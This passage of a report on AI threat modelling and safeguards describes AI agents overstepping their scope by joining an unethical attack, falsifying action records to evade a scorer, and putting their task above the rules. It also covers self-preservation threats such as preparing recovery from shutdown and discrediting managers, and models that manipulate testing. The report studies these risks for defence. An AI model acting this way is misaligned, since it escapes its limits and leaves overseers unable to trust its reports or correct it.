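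But the investigators' account contains no threat of replacement and no grievance. The pressure came from the goal of completing the task, which is present in almost everything an agent does. If ordinary tasks can create enough pressure, an analyst can't save much effort by applying safeguards only when a recognised trigger appears.

The agents also helped one another when they had nothing to gain. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined partly because they were inclined to help their peers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account, Cotra, one of the investigators, describes agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Safeguards that change a single agent's incentives may not work on an agent that will sacrifice its own result. Martin and Mercer had described AI systems as not inherently social, working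 in teams only when humans assign them to. That difference from humans now looks smaller, although one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

The threat of detection also seems to have encouraged concealment in this incident. The instructions allowed only one method and told agents that any other would fail. The agents discussed this rule at length. They believed the scorer would read the record of their actions, so they looked for ways to falsify that record. They had managed to fake some entries in about 7% of the records METR examined, mostly as small tests. OpenAI had not set up the check they expected. A failure of prevention can therefore also weaken the monitoring meant to catch it.

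METR had a related problem in its own work. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them, and these agents often accepted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. A company that monitors one model with a similar one should expect the two to share some failures. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other, which might reduce the problem.

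METR relied on AI analysis, so its findings on motive call for caution. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the incident can't establish how common this behaviour is. Still, it shows that harm can arise in ways the blackmail scenario doesn't represent.

### Wiser Human's next steps and the missing outputs

Wiser Human also plans to look beyond threats to an agent. In her closing update on the project, which doesn't mention the incident, Gomez says future work will include agents with strong preferences for completing tasks, even when this requires unapproved behaviour. The organisation's recruitment form similarly describes safeguards designed around a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. This is a sensible extension of the method, but it has no published results yet.

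Wiser Human's *Contributor Workspace*, an undated page for volunteers, explains how the organisation plans to test more safeguards. Each idea starts with a trial on a small model, usually for less than $50. If it looks promising, it moves on to tests on three to ten leading models from several developers, and then to a pilot in a realistic setting with outside partners. The blackmail test would belong at the middle stage. A pilot would provide the first real evidence of whether a safeguard works in a company's ordinary operations.

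The aim of these experiments is to design an agent's environment so that safer behaviour becomes more likely. Despite the similar name, *environment shaping* is Wiser Human's term for a threat in which an agent pursues its assigned goal while subtly changing its surroundings to strengthen its own position. The agent might prepare its own recovery from a shutdown, or discredit a manager who could later restrict it.

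This threat is hard for both kinds of safeguard to handle. A monitor that checks actions one at a time could approve every step, because each would look like reasonable work. An escalation channel could even help the agent, since the founders list selective escalation as one way to undermine people who threaten its autonomy. The bank might check whether the invoice agent reports the same manager unusually often, but that needs months of records, which a single blackmail trial can't provide. The agents in the Hugging Face incident are not a clear example either, because Cotra thinks they were not trying very hard to pursue a long-term plan.

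The larger problem for an analyst choosing safeguards now is the lack of general guidance. Gomez promised that the general method, the map of preventive and detective safeguards, and the analysis of gaps would follow the experiment, probably as blog posts. In her closing update, she described the project as complete but listed only a research paper and code. Searches for the other three found nothing, although Wiser Human may have published them on its site or blog. Without them, an analyst has a tested way to reduce blackmail in one scenario but must still work out which safeguards suit the other threats on the list.

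## How the method compares with other AI threat modelling

Gomez's calculation gives a figure for how much a new safeguard must catch. AI developers mostly decide without such a figure, relying instead on lists of dangerous capabilities, tests that treat the model as an opponent, and increasingly, written arguments that a system is safe. An analyst could apply any of these methods to the AI that assesses software releases, for which the illustrative figures were a 3% risk per assessment and a 1% tolerance.

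| Approach | Question for the analyst | Evidence needed | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human's method | How likely is this harm, and can we accept that? | A likelihood for each step, and a tolerance | How effective a safeguard must be |
| Capability threshold | Could the AI do severe harm? | Capability tests, expert judgement, sometimes the AI's role | Whether to require stronger safeguards |
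| Worst-case threat modelling | If the AI tried to do harm, would the safeguards hold? | Deliberate attacks on the safeguards | What the AI may have access to |
| Safety case | Does the evidence show that the system is safe enough for this use? | Any of the above, tied to specific claims | Whether to go ahead |

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes one that nearly describes the software assessor. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. It applies once such systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside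 major AI companies, where a system could manipulate how the company trains and deploys its successors, or the evidence about their safety.

The result therefore depends on where the assessor is used. An assessor that checks updates to a retailer's website almost certainly falls below the threshold, however persuasive it is, while one that advises an AI developer on releasing its next model may well be above it. The threshold requires only that serious sabotage be plausible, so nobody has to estimate how often the assessor would slant a summary.

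At that point, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong argument that their systems will not carry out such sabotage, but it says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. Earlier versions of its policy were stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they set required safeguards for each capability level, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months that analyses the residual risk, but it sets no numerical limit for that risk.

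OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion, the skill that matters most in the assessor's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, bypassing safeguards and deliberately underperforming in tests belong to a separate group of research categories, for which evaluation methods are still inadequate. The assessor could therefore be dangerous in the way Gomez describes without reaching a tracked threshold, but a company could enter the same scenario in its risk register today.

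Thresholds have the advantage that a developer can act on them while the likelihood of harm is still unknown. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments, and did not need to estimate how often anyone would use Astra for an attack.

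But a threshold doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework commits OpenAI to little because its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In November it proposed industry-wide limits, the first of which would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). This first limit is closer to Gomez's approach because it makes a safeguard's performance part of the test.

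### Assuming that the model is misaligned

Google DeepMind's approach has two lines of defence against misalignment. It first tries to train a model that does not pursue harmful goals, then plans for the possibility that training has failed. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat the AI at this second stage as an untrusted insider. They borrow from computer security, limiting what the system can reach and monitoring what it does. One of their examples of misalignment, much like the slanted summary, is an AI that gives confident answers which survive human scrutiny but which it knows to be wrong.

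In terms of Gomez's chain of steps, this approach removes the estimate with the least evidence behind it, the 50% chance that the agent slants the summary when it stands to gain. The analyst assumes that it always does:

0.2 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6% of assessments

The screener must now catch 83.3% of harmful summaries instead of 66.7%. An AI that is trying hard may also be better at hiding the slant and persuading the manager. If every attempt succeeded, the risk would be 20% and the required catch rate 95%. This caution may lead the company to accept more false alarms, or give up a useful system, to prevent something the AI would never have done.

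Some misalignment researchers go further and leave the model's character out of the analysis. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) focus on where a company deploys an AI, what its surroundings let it do and what it has permission to do. They do this because researchers don't yet understand well enough how capabilities and propensities contribute to a loss of control. They would give the assessor only the permissions its task requires. They also warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions, which is a reason to take that decision away from the manager who reads the summaries.

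Worst-case analysis has a narrower scope than a risk register. Shah and colleagues leave out honest mistakes because they expect ordinary testing to keep them a much smaller source of severe harm than misuse or misalignment. That is reasonable for harm to humanity as a whole, but a company releasing software would still want to know how often the assessor misreads a test result.

### Safety cases

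A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shah and colleagues describe two kinds for misuse, and both could be adapted to the assessor. The first is an argument that the system is incapable of the harm, which would be hard to show for an AI chosen for its skill at writing summaries. The second relies on a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards to test whether they work.

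The approaches fit together here. Capability tests can supply some of the step likelihoods, a worst-case assumption can replace the step that nobody can measure, and the tolerance gives the argument a target. A safety case for the assessor might rest on three claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The AI can reach the manager only through the screener | Review of its access and permissions |
| Without the screener, at most 6% of assessments would end in a manipulated release | Trials of persuasive summaries on managers, assuming the AI slants a summary whenever it stands to gain |
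| The screener and its reviewers stop more than 83.3% of those | Attacks by a red team that knows how the screener works |

If all three claims hold, the risk is below 1%. Writing out the argument also makes the first claim explicit, when it would otherwise be an unstated assumption in the calculation. The assessor also can't be allowed to summarise the evidence for its own safety case. Anthropic raises a similar concern that more advanced systems may do much of the research behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate it.

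OpenAI now wants arguments of this type during training as well as before release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

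Gomez worked on one of the practical difficulties before she co-founded Wiser Human. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues note that other industries usually write a safety case before deployment and seldom revise it, while an AI system and its surroundings keep changing. They propose software that links each claim to measurements and flags the claims that need review when those measurements change, and they demonstrate it on a template for offensive cyber capabilities. For the assessor, a fall in the screener's catch rate or a new version of the underlying model would prompt a review of the third claim. Ben M'Barek was not an author.

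The developers are already familiar with risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the policies of twelve companies. The criteria cover identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, which is close to the cycle in ISO 31000. OpenAI says that its Frontier Governance Framework, a document on its legal obligations, draws on risk-management standards including ISO 42001. Gomez adds the explicit risk tolerance and the calculation that works backwards from it.

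### Harms without a track record

That calculation needs likelihoods, and the most common objection is that nobody has them for harms that have never happened, such as an AI system gaining lasting power through manipulation.

Gomez's 2024 project takes its answer from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. For Hubbard, measuring something means using observations to reduce uncertainty about it and stating the result in numbers, so an estimate can be useful without being precise. If the analyst has no idea how often managers approve a slanted summary, she might estimate anywhere between 5% and 95%. With the original figures for the other steps, the risk is then between 0.3% and 5.7%, and the company can't tell whether it exceeds the tolerance. A trial in which 20 of 40 managers approve would narrow the range for that step to roughly 35% to 65%, and the risk to between 2.1% and 3.9%.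 That is still imprecise, but the company now knows it needs a safeguard, provided the figures for the other steps are about right.

However, Hubbard's definition depends on observations, and a simulation can produce a narrow range without any new ones. A June 2026 preprint, which is not peer-reviewed, puts the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. Its model contains six threats, such as power-seeking AI and malicious misuse. It multiplies each threat's probability by the chances that two or three barriers fail, then adds the results. The inputs come from surveys and other literature on AI risk, and the authors often inferred a range where they had no direct figure.

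The interval is narrow largely because the simulation draws each input independently, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. In the preprint's own sensitivity analysis, setting the starting probabilities of all six threats to their low ends gives 8.2%, and setting them to their high ends gives 17.9%. Both results fall outside the 90% interval. If the barriers move to their extremes as well, the same formula gives about 4% and about 30%. Those extremes are unlikely if the inputs are independent, but a single shared error, such as experts overrating every barrier, would push many inputs the same way. The authors attribute the narrow interval to the model's consistency, but it is very weak evidence that anyone knows the risk precisely.

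When likelihood estimates are this weak, a company could respond to observed behaviour instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a warning system from intelligence agencies. The system tracks seven types of behaviour, including deception and manipulation, and raises the warning level as evidence moves from the laboratory to real use. A slanted summary found only in testing would be Level 1, an isolated case at a company Level 2, and a consistent pattern across deployments Level 3. This gives managers a reason to act without a probability, but it works poorly for harm that is well hidden or can happen only once.

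### An opponent that adapts

A single failure rate may be misleading for an AI agent because, unlike a worn valve, the agent might behave well until it sees an opportunity, or learn which phrases the screener looks for. If the screener catches 80% of ordinary slanted summaries but only 40% of those written to evade it, the remaining risk rises from 0.6% to 1.8%.

The best reply is to measure the safeguard against an opponent that is trying to defeat it. In their tests for misuse, Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. An analyst can do the same here and use the worst catch rate in the calculation. This only works if the attack is strong. A model playing the attacker may hold back, and Anthropic warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate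 testing. The catch rate is therefore valid only for the attackers in the test, and the company should repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Ranking and scale

Many firms don't calculate with probabilities at all. They put each risk into a grid, called a risk matrix, with bands for likelihood on one side and bands for impact on the other. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose a firm scores each band from 1 to 3 and multiplies the two scores:

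| | Yearly likelihood | Impact | Matrix score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 11% (medium: 10% to 50%) | £110,000 (medium: £100,000 to £1 million) | 2 × 2 = 4 | £12,100 |
| Risk Y | 9% (low: under 10%) | £5 million (high: over £1 million) | 1 × 3 = 3 | £450,000 |

The matrix ranks X above Y, although the expected loss from Y is about 37 times larger. Cox found that matrices perform worst when the more likely risks are less severe, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. AI risks fit that description, since catastrophes are presumably much rarer than everyday failures.

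Gomez's calculation mostly avoids this problem because it keeps the actual probability and compares it with a tolerance. The problem returns if the company ranks the assessor by the register's impact rating of "high".

Replacing that rating with a number is hard because catastrophic harm has no natural unit. A count of deaths, for example, leaves out whether anyone could recover. As a partial solution, Stix and colleagues place twelve scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). From these they derive three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction.

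A company could set a separate tolerance for each degree, for instance 1% for a deviation and a far lower figure for anything worse. Then it would not have to decide how many website failures equal one catastrophe. Stix and colleagues do not estimate the likelihood of any of their scenarios, so the analyst would still have to find those estimates elsewhere.

### Risks that nobody listed

A register contains only the risks that somebody thought of. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes a related problem at OpenAI, which was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds have the same weakness, since a safeguard that depends on a threshold stays off if the developer underestimates the capability.

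Some safeguards, however, work without a correct prediction. OpenAI now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access, which blocks many attacks whether or not anyone has described them. It has also introduced monitoring that samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin says this takes about 20% more computing. OpenAI requires the monitoring for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol, so if it underestimated a model again, it could still train that model without the monitoring.

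The company using the software assessor can also reserve part of its tolerance for routes that nobody has listed. At the 80% target, the known route accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% limit, which leaves 0.4 for the others. No test can show that 0.4 is enough, so restricting the assessor's access is the safer protection.
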